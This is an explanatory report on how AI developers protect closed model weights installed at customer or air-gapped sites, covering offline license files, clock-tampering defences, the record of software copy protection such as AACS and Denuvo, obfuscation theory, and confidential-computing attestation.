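The Los Alamos installation is the clearest public case of a leading developer handing the weights of one of its best closed models to another organization. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or another model from the same series on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. By the time the weights arrived in briefcases in May 2025, OpenAI could supply o3, which it had released to the public the month before.

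Venado is much larger than a commercial appliance. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that the machine has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU, and another 920 processors. Researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories share it, and they use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

By late August, the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network for weapons work. Vox reported that the move cut off several scientific projects that had been using the machine, and that the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A copy of a model on an isolated network serves only people with access to that network, so an organization with both secret and ordinary work may need two copies, which gives the developer a second copy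 to worry about.

The government supplies the computer and the laboratory runs it. None of the published accounts explains whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights, whether OpenAI's staff still maintain the software, or how a newer model would arrive. On August 28, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI has since released several more generations of models. OpenAI refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado but doesn't name them.

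Los Alamos is an unusual customer, with armed guards, cleared staff and decades of experience keeping secrets, so OpenAI's willingness to send weights there doesn't show that it would send them to a bank. Anthropic has instead made its Claude models available for secret work on classified networks that cloud companies operate.

### The offers side by side

| Offer | Who supplies the hardware | Who administers the system | Can the customer read the model files? | How updates arrive | Lag behind the hosted version |
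|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected (preview) | The customer, to Google's specification | Google manages the software; the customer maintains the machine | The design is meant to prevent it | Over the internet, from Google | About three months at launch; more than a generation by October 2026, if the release notes are current |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google designs it | Google, a partner or both | Not disclosed | By laptop for the portable appliance; not disclosed for full racks | Not disclosed |
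| Microsoft's large models on Foundry Local | The customer | The customer, with Microsoft's support | Not disclosed | With Microsoft's support; method not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cohere private deployment | The customer | The customer | Not disclosed, but the public instructions involve no separate key | The customer can download a new container and copy it in | Not disclosed |
| Mistral self-hosted products | The customer | Not disclosed | Yes for open-weight models; not disclosed for any closed ones | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
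| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The US government | The laboratory runs the computer; OpenAI's role is not disclosed | Not disclosed | First copy by courier; later updates not disclosed | About a month at delivery; not disclosed since |

The gaps in the last column matter to buyers as much as those about security. Updates can be slow because developers have to test each new model on the approved hardware and get it to every site. Developers might also prefer to ship an older model because they would lose less if someone stole it, although none of these vendors gives that as a reason. If the local copy falls behind the best open-weight models, the customer loses its main reason for choosing a closed model.

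## License files and expiring keys without a network connection

A developer with no link to the customer's machine can still set a date on which its software should stop working. It usually does this with a license file, a small signed file that lets software run for a stated customer, machine or period. The machine already holds everything needed to check the license, so the check works without a network, but the developer can't revoke the license before the date in the file.

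### How a license check works

Suppose a vendor sells a bank one year's use of a model on one server. The vendor writes a short file containing the bank's name, the product, an identifier for the server, and a start and end date. It then computes a digital signature from those contents with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the vendor. The software comes with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them.

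When the bank starts the software, the program works through four steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the license file. If anyone has altered a single character, such as the last digit of the year, the signature no longer matches and the program stops.
2. It reads the identifier of the machine it is running on and compares it with the one in the file.
3. It reads the machine's clock and checks that the date falls within the license period.
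4. If everything matches, it loads the model.

A careful vendor also repeats the check while the software is running, because a server can go for months without a restart.

The second step, node-locking, ties a license to one machine. It stops the bank from copying the software and the license to a second server. Many vendors identify the machine by its MAC address, a number assigned to its network card. Other vendors skip this step and license the whole organization.

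The signature is the strongest part of the check. Nobody can realistically forge one without the private key, so the bank can't write itself a longer license. The identifier and the date are weaker because both come from a machine that the bank controls. The program is also on that machine, and people have defeated many license checks by editing the software to skip them.

### Licenses that carry the decryption key

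In the simplest design, the weights are on the disk in readable form, and the license check only determines whether the vendor's program will start. Anyone who copies the weights and loads them into a different program avoids the check.

In a stronger design, the vendor encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key, or some of the information needed to derive it, in the license file. Someone who obtains the package without a license file then cannot read the weights, even if they edit the program to skip the license check.

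Encrypting the weights does much less against a customer whose license has run out than against someone who never had one. A key that decrypts the weights in January will still decrypt the same files two years later. The expiry date works only because the vendor's program checks it. A customer who has held a valid license for even one day has had everything needed to decrypt that version of the model, though extracting the key may take some skill.

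The vendor can encrypt the next version with a new key, so a former customer can use only the old version. This limit is useful when models improve quickly, since a two-year-old model may be worth little. Some systems also withhold the key until the machine passes remote attestation, but that requires specialized processors.

### Microsoft's disconnected containers

Microsoft's disconnected containers are among the best-documented examples of AI software that uses license files. They provide speech recognition, synthetic speech, translation, text analysis, and the reading of documents such as invoices. These services are smaller than the large language models that Google or Cohere installs, and all of them run on ordinary processors.

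A customer first has to apply to Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *General questions*, the applicant needs an enterprise agreement or an equivalent, and a reason to work offline, such as a site without internet access or rules against sending any data to the cloud. Microsoft must also consider the applicant a strategic customer or partner. Microsoft replies within 10 business days and may reject applicants who use a personal email address, apply on another organization's behalf or give a poor justification.

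Running a container requires this approval, but downloading one from Microsoft's regular download service does not appear to. In Cohere's published procedure, by contrast, the license ID controls only the download.

Once approved, the customer pays for a year in advance and downloads the container. Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes the next steps for its document-reading services. The customer's staff start the container once on a machine with an internet connection, using a secret key from their Microsoft account, and this run downloads the license file. The container can then run offline. Each time staff start it, they have to connect it to two folders, one with the license file and one for records of its use.

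The license file contains an expiry date and works only with the type of container Microsoft approved. Microsoft says the software also uses it as a key to decrypt "certain files" in the container, but doesn't identify them. If those files include the model's weights, someone who downloads the container without a license can't read the weights. If they include only parts of the program, the weights have much less protection.

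These encrypted files can change when Microsoft releases a new version, and the new container may then fail to start with an old license. Microsoft therefore advises customers to download a new license file with each new version. A customer that can no longer get new licenses can keep running its current version until its license expires, but may not be able to update it.

The instructions don't mention a machine identifier, so the licenses don't appear to be tied to specific machines. Microsoft's product terms let a customer install any number of containers on hardware reserved for its own use, as long as their combined usage stays within the amount the customer has paid for.

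That limit is hard to check. A connected container reports its usage to Microsoft for billing, while a disconnected one writes its records to the customer's disk. The customer can produce a report for any month from these records, but the published instructions include no step for sending it to Microsoft. The instructions and terms also don't mention anything that would stop a disconnected container at the limit. Unless Microsoft protects the records in a way it hasn't described, an administrator could delete or edit them. Payment in advance guarantees Microsoft a minimum income, but it doesn't show whether the customer used more than it bought.

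The container stops if the customer hasn't reactivated its license by the end of the license period. Trial licenses last one month and can be renewed twice, for a total of three months.

Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, described a customer testing speech recognition on an air-gapped network. The container had warned that its license would expire in three days. Ghosh posted the question on a Friday, and the license was due to expire that Sunday. Within two hours, a Microsoft employee replied that the customer could buy an annual license or switch to a connected container. Because a connected container needs an internet link for billing, an air-gapped customer could realistically choose only the annual license. The exchange doesn't show whether the customer renewed in time. Interrupting a trial does little harm, but the same short warning could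 be a serious problem for a hospital that depended on the software.

### NVIDIA's offline license server

According to NVIDIA's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*, the NVIDIA License System has a version for air-gapped sites. It manages licenses for AI Enterprise, a collection of tools for building and running AI systems, and vGPU, which divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines. NVIDIA's manuals cover software tools rather than model weights, but a developer of closed models would face the same problems.

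The customer installs a license server, a program that lends licenses to other machines on the internal network. On an air-gapped network, an administrator has to enter the server's ID by hand in NVIDIA's online portal. The administrator then downloads a license file for that server, carries it across the air gap and installs it. NVIDIA limits the file to three years from download. The portal offers the first file only once, so staff have to keep it safe until they install it.

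Each virtual machine then borrows a license from the server, for one day by default and seven days at most, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. NVIDIA therefore uses short licenses where machines can renew them automatically and a long one where a person has to carry a file.

NVIDIA introduced the three-year limit fairly recently, in release 3.4 of the system, and described it as a security enhancement. It also warned that new versions of vGPU and AI Enterprise would be unable to get a license from older license servers, which gave customers a strong reason to upgrade those servers. A vendor can tighten its licensing terms this way even at sites it can't reach, as long as the customer wants the newer software.

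A machine that can't reach any license server can use a node-locked license file instead. NVIDIA issues a separate file for each machine, along with an index that matches the files to MAC addresses, and an administrator copies each file to its machine. In the current release, 4.0.0, customers can generate these files in the portal without first setting up a license server.

Node-locking causes problems when hardware breaks. NVIDIA requires a new license file for its network management software, UFM, if the customer replaces the server or its network card. The customer can regenerate the file only twice before having to contact NVIDIA. This limit makes it harder to license extra machines by reporting false repairs, but it also affects honest customers with unreliable hardware.

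vGPU software doesn't stop abruptly if it has no license. It starts at full capability, slows down after 20 minutes and becomes more restricted after 24 hours. Full capability returns when it obtains a license, although users may have to restart some applications. A model vendor could do something similar by slowing the model's answers, which would give administrators time to fix a licensing fault before users lost the service. For some uses of vGPU, NVIDIA doesn't check for a license at all and relies on the contract.

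### Why an offline license can't be revoked early

When software has to contact the vendor regularly, as the connected version of Gemini does, the vendor can revoke a license by refusing the next request. An offline license needs no further contact, so its signature remains valid until the expiry date, even if the customer stops paying, comes under sanctions or breaks the contract the day after installation.

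The vendor can add a list of canceled licenses to its next update, but a customer that knows its license is on the list has no reason to install the update. The vendor can also withhold updates and support, which puts pressure on a customer that needs them but doesn't stop its existing copy from running.

NVIDIA's procedure for returning licenses also depends on the customer's cooperation. If NVIDIA hosts the license server, the customer can remove licenses from it through the online portal. With an offline server, an administrator has to remove the licenses on the server itself, export a return file and upload it to the portal. Returning licenses lets the customer use them on another server, but a customer that wants to keep using software it no longer has a right to can leave them where they are.

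A vendor can shorten the delay by requiring regular contact. Microsoft's standard terms for Azure Local, its system for running cloud software on a customer's own machines, require a connection to Microsoft at least once every 30 days. The terms for one of its database products require a usage report every 30 days, but let customers report through an "indirect export mode" instead of a direct connection. A vendor of air-gapped models could issue each month's license in exchange for an exported usage report, though it would still have to trust the machine that produced the report.

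### Protecting the clock

Offline software usually gets the date from the machine's own clock, which an administrator can change. Setting the clock back to before the license expired makes the license look valid again. This would seriously disrupt a server that processes payments, but it matters less on a machine that only runs a language model. The logs would show the wrong dates and some security certificates might fail, but most of the model's answers would be the same.

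A common defense is to save the latest date that the software has seen and stop if the clock later shows an earlier one. Zebra's *Time Tampering*, a page from a manufacturer of scanners and industrial cameras, warns that any backward change to the date or time produces a license error. Foundry's *How to resolve the "Clock setback detected" error message* describes a similar check in visual effects software. A large clock change can stop it from running, whether the license belongs to one machine or comes from a shared server. (This company is unrelated to Microsoft's Foundry products.)

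The software can also compare a machine's clock with the license server's. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine can't obtain a license if the two clocks differ by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA lists this behavior as "not a bug" because the check is meant to prevent problems from clocks that someone has turned back. But on an air-gapped site, the customer controls both clocks and could change them together without exceeding the 10-minute limit, so the vendor needs another check to catch this.

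The saved date is also vulnerable because it is stored on the customer's machine. Administrators routinely take snapshots, which are full copies of a virtual machine that they can restore if an update goes wrong. Restoring an old snapshot also restores the old saved date, so the software has no record that time has passed. NVIDIA's license server can detect some restorations. It then stops creating the configuration files that new machines need to find it until an administrator downloads a reset file from NVIDIA's portal and uploads it to the server. On an air-gapped site, someone has to carry in this additional file. A clock or counter inside tamper-resistant hardware is more reliable because restoring a disk doesn't change it.

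Clock checks can also lock out honest customers. NVIDIA says daylight saving time is a common cause of its 10-minute error, because one machine may adjust its clock while the other doesn't. Many connected computers correct their clocks over the internet, but an air-gapped site has to run its own time service.

Missing certificates can cause similar problems. Windows updates normally supply the certificates needed to verify timestamps. NVIDIA's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* describes air-gapped machines that could not obtain a license because they lacked these certificates. A vendor that adds stricter checks therefore needs support staff who can resolve such failures without logging in to the machine.

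### How long a license should last

A shorter license limits how long a former customer can keep using the model, but requires more renewals. If a contract ends early and is equally likely to end at any point in the license period, the license stays valid afterward for half the period on average. That is 18 months for a three-year license and about 15 days for a monthly one.

The average can be misleading because customers may have some control over the timing. A customer that expects a dispute could download a new three-year file just beforehand and have almost three years left. But many contracts end on the planned date, and the vendor can set the license to expire that day, leaving no extra time. So the calculation applies mainly to contracts that end unexpectedly.

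More frequent renewals create more chances for a mistake. The table gives illustrative figures for a vendor with 100 air-gapped sites, each of which misses 1% of its renewals.

| License period | Average unauthorized use after an early end | Longest possible | Renewals per site each year | Missed renewals across 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | About 15 days | One month | 12 | 12 a year |
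| One year | 6 months | One year | 1 | 1 a year |
| Three years | 18 months | Three years | One every three years | One every three years |

The table probably understates outages under the three-year license. Staff who renew every month develop a routine, but after three years the person who installed the file may have left, and nobody else may know how to replace it. If sites missed one in ten of their three-year renewals, the vendor's customers would have about three outages a year, still fewer than with monthly licenses.

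A formula can combine the costs of unauthorized use and outages. Let *T* be the license period in years, *q* the yearly chance that the contract ends early, and *c* the cost of a full year's unauthorized use. Let *p* be the chance of missing a renewal and *d* the cost of the resulting outage. The expected cost per year is then *qcT*/2 for unauthorized use plus *pd*/*T* for outages, and the total is lowest when *T* = √(2*pd*/(*qc*)).

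Suppose that 5% of contracts end early each year, sites miss 1% of renewals, and an outage does as much harm as 30 days of unauthorized use. The best license period is then about 66 days. This period grows with the square root of the harm from an outage, so an outage four times as harmful only doubles it, to about 132 days. These inputs are invented, and no vendor has published real ones, but at these rates a three-year license makes sense only if outages are extremely harmful or unauthorized use does little harm.

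The vendor and the customer would also choose different license periods, because unauthorized use harms the vendor and an outage harms the customer. Microsoft does not guarantee the availability of disconnected containers, on the grounds that the customer controls the machines. A hospital would reasonably ask for a long license, while the developer of a leading model would want a short one. The formula also assumes that the former customer does not tamper with the license check. A shorter period does not stop someone who has removed the check or already copied the decrypted weights.

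Both sides can reduce the risk of an outage without making the license much longer. The vendor can send the next file a week or two before the current one expires, and the software can show repeated warnings. A grace period after expiry also helps, but each day of it gives a former customer another day of use. A monthly license with 10 days' grace would allow about 25 days of unauthorized use on average.

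Each renewal at an air-gapped site also means bringing in and inspecting another file. A site that installs security updates every month can bring in the license on the same drive. One that installs updates every three months would have to make extra trips for a monthly license, so a quarterly license may suit it better. However, a quarterly license would allow an average of about 45 days' unauthorized use if the contract ended early.

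## How well software copy protection has worked

A license check works until the customer tampers with it, and companies that sell software, films and games have spent decades trying to build checks that resist tampering. Their protections have often delayed copying by weeks or months, which can be worth a lot to a game publisher. But they have rarely stopped determined people for good when those people own the machine, so this history gives a model developer little reason to rely on software alone.

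### Dongles, product keys and disc encryption

A dongle is a small device that plugs into a computer and unlocks a program. Simple dongles only confirm that they are present. Pirates defeated many of these by changing the program to ignore the dongle's response, or by writing software that imitated the dongle. Stronger dongles contain a processor and run an essential part of the program, so someone who copies everything on the computer still has only part of the program.

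Customers lose and break dongles, and ordinary consumers never accepted them. They have lasted mainly in expensive specialist software, such as engineering design tools. Running part of the product inside protected hardware would help protect AI models too, but a USB device is far too slow to do much of a large model's arithmetic. A dongle for a language model would need its own graphics processors and memory, which would make it a sealed server.

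A product key is a code that the buyer types in during installation. The program can't detect how many other people have used the same code, so any number of pirates can use one published key. Activation prevents this by making the program contact the vendor, which counts the machines using each key and can refuse more.

Microsoft introduced activation for Windows XP in 2001 but let large organizations install copies that skipped it, because activating thousands of PCs would have been tedious. A key for these business copies leaked before Windows XP went on sale, and pirates used it widely. Microsoft later blocked major updates for copies with that key, but copies already running kept working. A developer that ships models to air-gapped sites has to make a similar exception for its most trusted customers, since ordinary activation needs a connection.

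Disc encryption is the closest precedent for encrypted weights. A film player, like the software that runs a model, has to decrypt valuable data on the customer's machine. DVDs used a secret cipher with short keys, and hobbyists broke it completely in 1999. Its successor for high-definition discs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used a standard cipher with much longer keys. Hobbyists got around this cipher by finding the keys in the memory of PCs running licensed player programs. The first AACS discs went on sale in April 2006, and by February 2007 hobbyists had published a key that could decrypt every disc released up to then.

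The consortium behind AACS had planned for exposed keys. It canceled them, made users update their player programs, and put new keys on new discs. The first discs with the next version came out on May 22, 2007, five days after someone had defeated it. A version from April 2008 lasted five days, and one from that August was defeated on the day of its release, although two later versions lasted about six months each. The new keys did not protect discs that people had already bought.

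### How long protected games held out

The best measurements are for Denuvo, a product that publishers add to PC games to prevent tampering. Hobbyists known as crackers compete to defeat it and publish their results, so anyone can see roughly when each game was cracked. The table draws on Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* and, for April 2026, on HotHardware.

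| Period | How long the protection lasted |
|---|---|
| 2014 (launch) | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Crackers often released games on the day they went on sale |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Crackers caught up again |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked; the others usually fell well after release |
| By late April 2026 | People had reportedly cracked or bypassed every single-player game outside virtual reality, some within hours of release |

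Denuvo was rarely cracked from 2020 to 2025, but apparently only two people were trying to crack it at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. The protection was hard to defeat, and few people with the skill wanted to spend months on it without pay. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could attract attackers who are paid for their time.

The collapse in 2026 came from a new kind of bypass, which leaves the protection in place but returns false results to its checks from beneath the operating system. It works because the owner of a PC controls every layer of the machine, and the owner of a server usually does too. Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, promised countermeasures. HotHardware also relayed a report that some games might have to contact a server every 14 days, which would be impossible at an air-gapped site.

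Even a short delay before a game is cracked is valuable because big games earn most of their money soon after release. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online game store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, cracked games earned an average of 15% less in their first 12 weeks than comparable uncracked ones, and the median loss was 20%. The gap shrank every week. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that a quick crack reduced total revenue by 20% on average, while a crack after week 12 cost the publisher almost nothing.

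The comparison would be misleading if crackers targeted the best-selling games first. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly a game was cracked, which makes such targeting less likely, though crackers may have chosen games for other reasons. His data also end before the 2026 bypasses. On this evidence, copy protection that eventually fails can still pay for itself if the product earns its revenue quickly.

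### Unlicensed software in offices and homes

Business software has no equally clear record, because companies don't disclose that they have installed more copies than their licenses allow. The most widely quoted estimates come from BSA, a trade association of software companies that campaigns against unlicensed use. Flexera, which sells license management software, reported in 2018 that BSA estimated 37% of the software on personal computers was unlicensed and put its commercial value at $46.3 billion. North America and Western Europe accounted for $19 billion of that.

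According to BSA's *Methodology*, the figures are for 2017 and cover more than 110 national and regional economies. BSA worked with the research firm IDC and used more than 20,000 survey responses from 32 countries. Broadly, IDC estimates how much software a typical PC contains, multiplies that by the number of PCs, and subtracts the software that vendors sold. It counts the remainder as unlicensed.

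A small error in the first estimate therefore has a large effect on the result. Suppose IDC estimates that a group of PCs contains 100 programs and knows that vendors sold 63 of them. It would calculate an unlicensed share of 37%. If the PCs really contain 90 programs, only 27 are unlicensed, and the true share is 30%.

The method has drawn criticism for years. Geist (2009) argued that BSA's Canadian figure for that year was a guess. IDC had explained that the amount of software per PC was stable in low-piracy countries, and that it also studied Canada regularly using confidential methods. Geist took this as an admission that the figure was not based on new Canadian data.

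BSA's dollar figure also doesn't measure lost sales, because some people who use a program for free would never have paid for it. The estimate doesn't separate home use from office use, or deliberate piracy from carelessness, so it can't show how often businesses defeat a license check.

In its reply to Geist, IDC named "volume licensing errors" as one driver of piracy rates in mature markets. A company with a license for 500 machines can install the program on 600 without anyone cracking it. The US Navy, for instance, copied a German firm's graphics software onto far more computers than it had paid for. Business customers will probably overuse a developer's model in this way much more often than they steal it outright, and a license file tied to particular machines prevents such overuse reasonably well.

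### Flaws in the license managers themselves

Enforcement can also harm the customer. A license manager, the program that checks and issues licenses, often runs with broad privileges on machines the business depends on. If it has a security flaw, it makes the customer's network less secure, even though its purpose is to protect the vendor's product.

CodeMeter, a license manager from the German company Wibu-Systems, is the best-documented case. Researchers at the security company Claroty found six flaws in it in 2020. *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the worst flaw a severity score of 10.0 out of 10. The flaws could let attackers forge licenses, crash programs that depended on CodeMeter, and possibly run their own code on the customer's machine.

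An ordinary programming error can let attackers forge signed license files, even when the developer has chosen a sound signature scheme. CodeMeter incorrectly checked the signatures on one type of license file, so an attacker could create a file that it accepted as genuine.

Many other companies built CodeMeter into their products. CISA linked to notices from 15 affected vendors, including Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and the medical equipment maker Dräger. Claroty warned that these vendors' customers might not know they were running CodeMeter. SecurityWeek recalled that flaws in WibuKey, CodeMeter's predecessor, had already exposed industrial products to attack.

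Sentinel dongles, the main competing product, have had similar trouble. In 2018, the security company Kaspersky reported 14 flaws in their software, some of which could have given an attacker full control of the machine. Installing the software also opened a network connection that stayed open after the user unplugged the dongle.

These cases show that license managers can be dangerous, but not how often attackers exploit them. CISA knew of no public exploits for the CodeMeter flaws, and Wibu-Systems had released a fix before Claroty published the details. An air gap would block attacks from the internet, but an isolated site may wait months for the fix.

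A hospital or bank can reduce the danger by keeping the license manager on a separate machine and limiting what can connect to it. Its security staff will also want to examine the software, but developers of copy protection deliberately make their programs hard to examine, which hides mistakes from customers as well as pirates. A customer that chose an on-premises model for security therefore has good reason to ask for a simpler license check, even if it is easier to defeat.

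### What obfuscation theory rules out

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. Products like Denuvo use practical forms of it, which protect a program only if crackers give up before they succeed. Cryptographers have studied whether a stronger, mathematically guaranteed form is possible.

Cryptographers' most ambitious definition of program obfuscation is called virtual black-box obfuscation. It requires that people who hold the obfuscated program can't efficiently learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn by sending it queries and reading the answers. A customer with an AI model obfuscated this way on its own server would learn no more about the weights than a user of the developer's hosted service.

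In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses a specially designed program with two hidden passwords and a secret:

1. If someone enters the first password, the program outputs the second.
2. If someone enters another program, it runs that program on the first password. It reveals the secret if the second password comes out.

Anyone with a working copy of the program, however scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and obtain the secret. Someone who can only send queries has to guess a password, which is infeasible if the passwords are long enough. So no obfuscation can prevent a copy of the program from giving away something that queries don't.

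This rules out a universal method, but it may still be possible to protect particular programs this way. Cryptographers have done so for some simple ones, such as password checks, under certain assumptions. The program in the proof is artificial, so the result doesn't establish whether language models can be protected.

Other researchers have pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build this from well-studied mathematical assumptions. Their construction was far too slow for practical software, let alone a model with billions of weights. The definition also guarantees only that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of the same size with the same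 behavior, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

Even perfect obfuscation would not solve the main problem, which is that a thief could copy the entire obfuscated program and run it elsewhere. It would make it harder to retrain the model or remove its restrictions, and it might make a hidden mark identifying the customer harder to find and erase.

An expiry date has the same weakness. Suppose a developer builds the license check so deeply into an obfuscated model that nobody can separate them, and the model answers only when it receives a current date signed by the developer. A former customer can restore an old copy of the whole system and give it an old signed date. The program receives the same inputs as before, so it behaves the same way. The developer could instead sign each query, but that requires a connection. Without one, an expiry date that the customer can't bypass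 requires hardware that the customer can't copy or reset.

### How weights differ from programs

A developer of on-premises models has a large advantage over a game publisher because it knows its customers. Millions of people can buy a game and attack it at home, whereas a closed model might go to a few dozen organizations with known addresses and with assets and reputations to lose.

In September 2026, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker called voices38. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that the company asked a US court for damages and an order against cracking any future game. The cracker had released five games in a single day earlier that month, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

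The court let Denuvo demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, reported in November that these demands had not revealed the cracker's name. Discord had only a deleted account, Reddit objected to the request, and Valve's records contained a mix of billing names and countries. voices38 kept releasing cracked games. Legal threats may have worked on other people. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a group known for the new bypasses shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern.

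A developer that finds a bank running its model without a license wouldn't need to subpoena a chat service to find out whom to sue. The bank also has a reason to watch its own staff, since it could be liable for what they take. The developer's advantage is smaller against a government, which may be hard to sue in its own courts, and it disappears if an employee leaks the files anonymously and the developer can't tell which site they came from.

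In most other respects, weights are harder to protect than a game. A cracker has to defeat the protection while keeping the game's program working, and companies like Denuvo make this difficult by entangling the two. Someone who steals readable weights can run them in other software that doesn't have the developer's license check. This makes weights more like films on encrypted discs, whose protection attackers defeated by finding keys in memory.

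A former customer that only wants to keep using its model after the license expires already has the developer's program and can leave the weights encrypted, so a bypass like the ones that defeated Denuvo would be enough. Fear of a lawsuit probably deters such a customer more than the quality of the copy protection does.

A model also needs protection for longer than a game does. Most of Denuvo's benefit comes in a game's first 12 weeks, but a model's license often runs for a year or more. If a developer earns its fees evenly over a year and someone publishes the weights at the end of week 12, the developer has yet to earn 77% of the year's revenue. It wouldn't lose all of this, because most banks and hospitals would keep paying for a legal copy with support. But it might lose sales to less scrupulous buyers, and rivals could study the model or build on it.

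The commercial damage from a stolen model fades as better models appear. The danger of misuse may last longer, because the developer can't recall the stolen copy, and a model that can help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon can still do so after its successor comes out.

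## Sealed appliances and hardware-locked weights

Software protection fails mainly because a machine's owner can change the software. Hardware locking moves the check into the chips, which are much harder to change. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine receives the key only after its chips prove they are running the developer's approved program. This stops an administrator from simply copying the model, and on a well-configured server it reduces speed by only a few percent. But in October 2025, researchers defeated the proof on current servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a customer that owns the server can have both.

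### The Google Search Appliance

Long before Gemini, Google sold the Google Search Appliance, a sealed server that companies connected to their own networks to search internal documents. Darrow (2016) described it as Google's first product for businesses, introduced in 2002. According to ITPro's *Google's new search appliance can index 10 million files*, one version combined Google's search software and a database in a single thin server with Dell hardware.

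Customers managed the appliance through a web page. Google's *Administration > License* lists what they could see there, including the machine's ID number, the days left on the license and the maximum number of pages the machine could serve. Google emailed new license keys, so renewal apparently didn't require a connection between the appliance and Google.

Kehoe explained in *Hard to Say Goodbye* that the Google appliance's software stopped working at the end of the license period. But Real Story Group's *Keeping Google Appliances past two years* told owners that some older appliances, which were under an earlier license, would keep running past their end date. Google could therefore choose whether a sealed machine stopped working when its license ended.

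In February 2016, Google told its sales partners that it would stop selling the hardware. Existing customers could buy one-year renewals through 2017, and renewals would end in 2018. A company whose appliance needed a current license had about two years to replace it, even if the machine still worked.

The product shows that businesses will buy a machine that stops working on a date the vendor sets. It is weak evidence about whether a sealed machine can prevent theft, because few thieves would have valued a copy of the search software as highly as the weights of a leading AI model. Google also designed it years before server processors could prevent a machine's owner from reading its memory.

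### How the chips keep the weights locked

Confidential computing relies on an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The confidential virtual machine that runs Gemini on a customer's server is one kind of enclave. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the chips use built-in keys to encrypt data as it leaves the processor for memory.

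Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for running a model this way, and names customers' premises as one place to use it. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) Adapted to a server with a GPU, the design works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own systems and sends them to the customer. The files are useless without the key.
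2. The server starts a loading program inside an enclave. The processor computes a hash of this program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that the chipmaker vouches for. The GPU signs a similar statement about itself.
4. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys. It includes the public key in the signed statement and keeps the private key in the enclave.
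5. A key service checks the signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loading program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The temporary keys are necessary because the customer's administrator controls the network around the enclave. An administrator who intercepts the reply in step 5 can't read it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

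Any change to the program alters its hash, and the key service then withholds the key, so editing the program doesn't defeat this check as it can with a license file. The administrator can still copy the encrypted files, but they are useless unless the key leaks or someone eventually breaks the encryption.

The loading program contains no secrets, so the customer can inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving all parties the source code and building the program so that the same code always produces an identical file. Each party can then confirm that the program on the server matches the code it read. A bank needs this assurance because the program handles every prompt, and the developer needs it because a bug could leak the weights.

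The weights also need protection inside the GPU. NVIDIA began shipping the H100, a GPU with this protection, in 2023. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, including the H100 and the newer B200. Other AI chips have been slower to add this protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) noted that Google's own AI chips, TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. That may be one reason Google uses NVIDIA chips for Gemini on customers' premises.

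Researchers have also tried to protect models on machines whose GPUs lack this feature. In *Amulet* (2025), the enclave decrypts the weights, disguises them and sends the disguised version to an ordinary GPU, then converts the GPU's results back into the real answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using a device's security hardware to stop licensed weights from moving to another device. The paper presents the idea as new, but Google already does something close to it by registering and attesting each Gemini server.

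With hardware locking, the developer no longer has to trust the customer's administrators, but it does have to trust Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and whoever wrote the loading program.

### Where the key service goes without a network

With the connected version of Gemini, Google can check the machine from its own data center. An air-gapped machine can't reach an outside key service, so the developer has to install the service on site or have someone carry messages back and forth.

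The developer could install its own key server on the customer's isolated network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against leaving a key service under another party's control, protected only by software rules, because whoever runs the machine can bypass them. A key server in the customer's rack therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware.

Another option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that never shuts down, but a power cut at an isolated site would then be serious.

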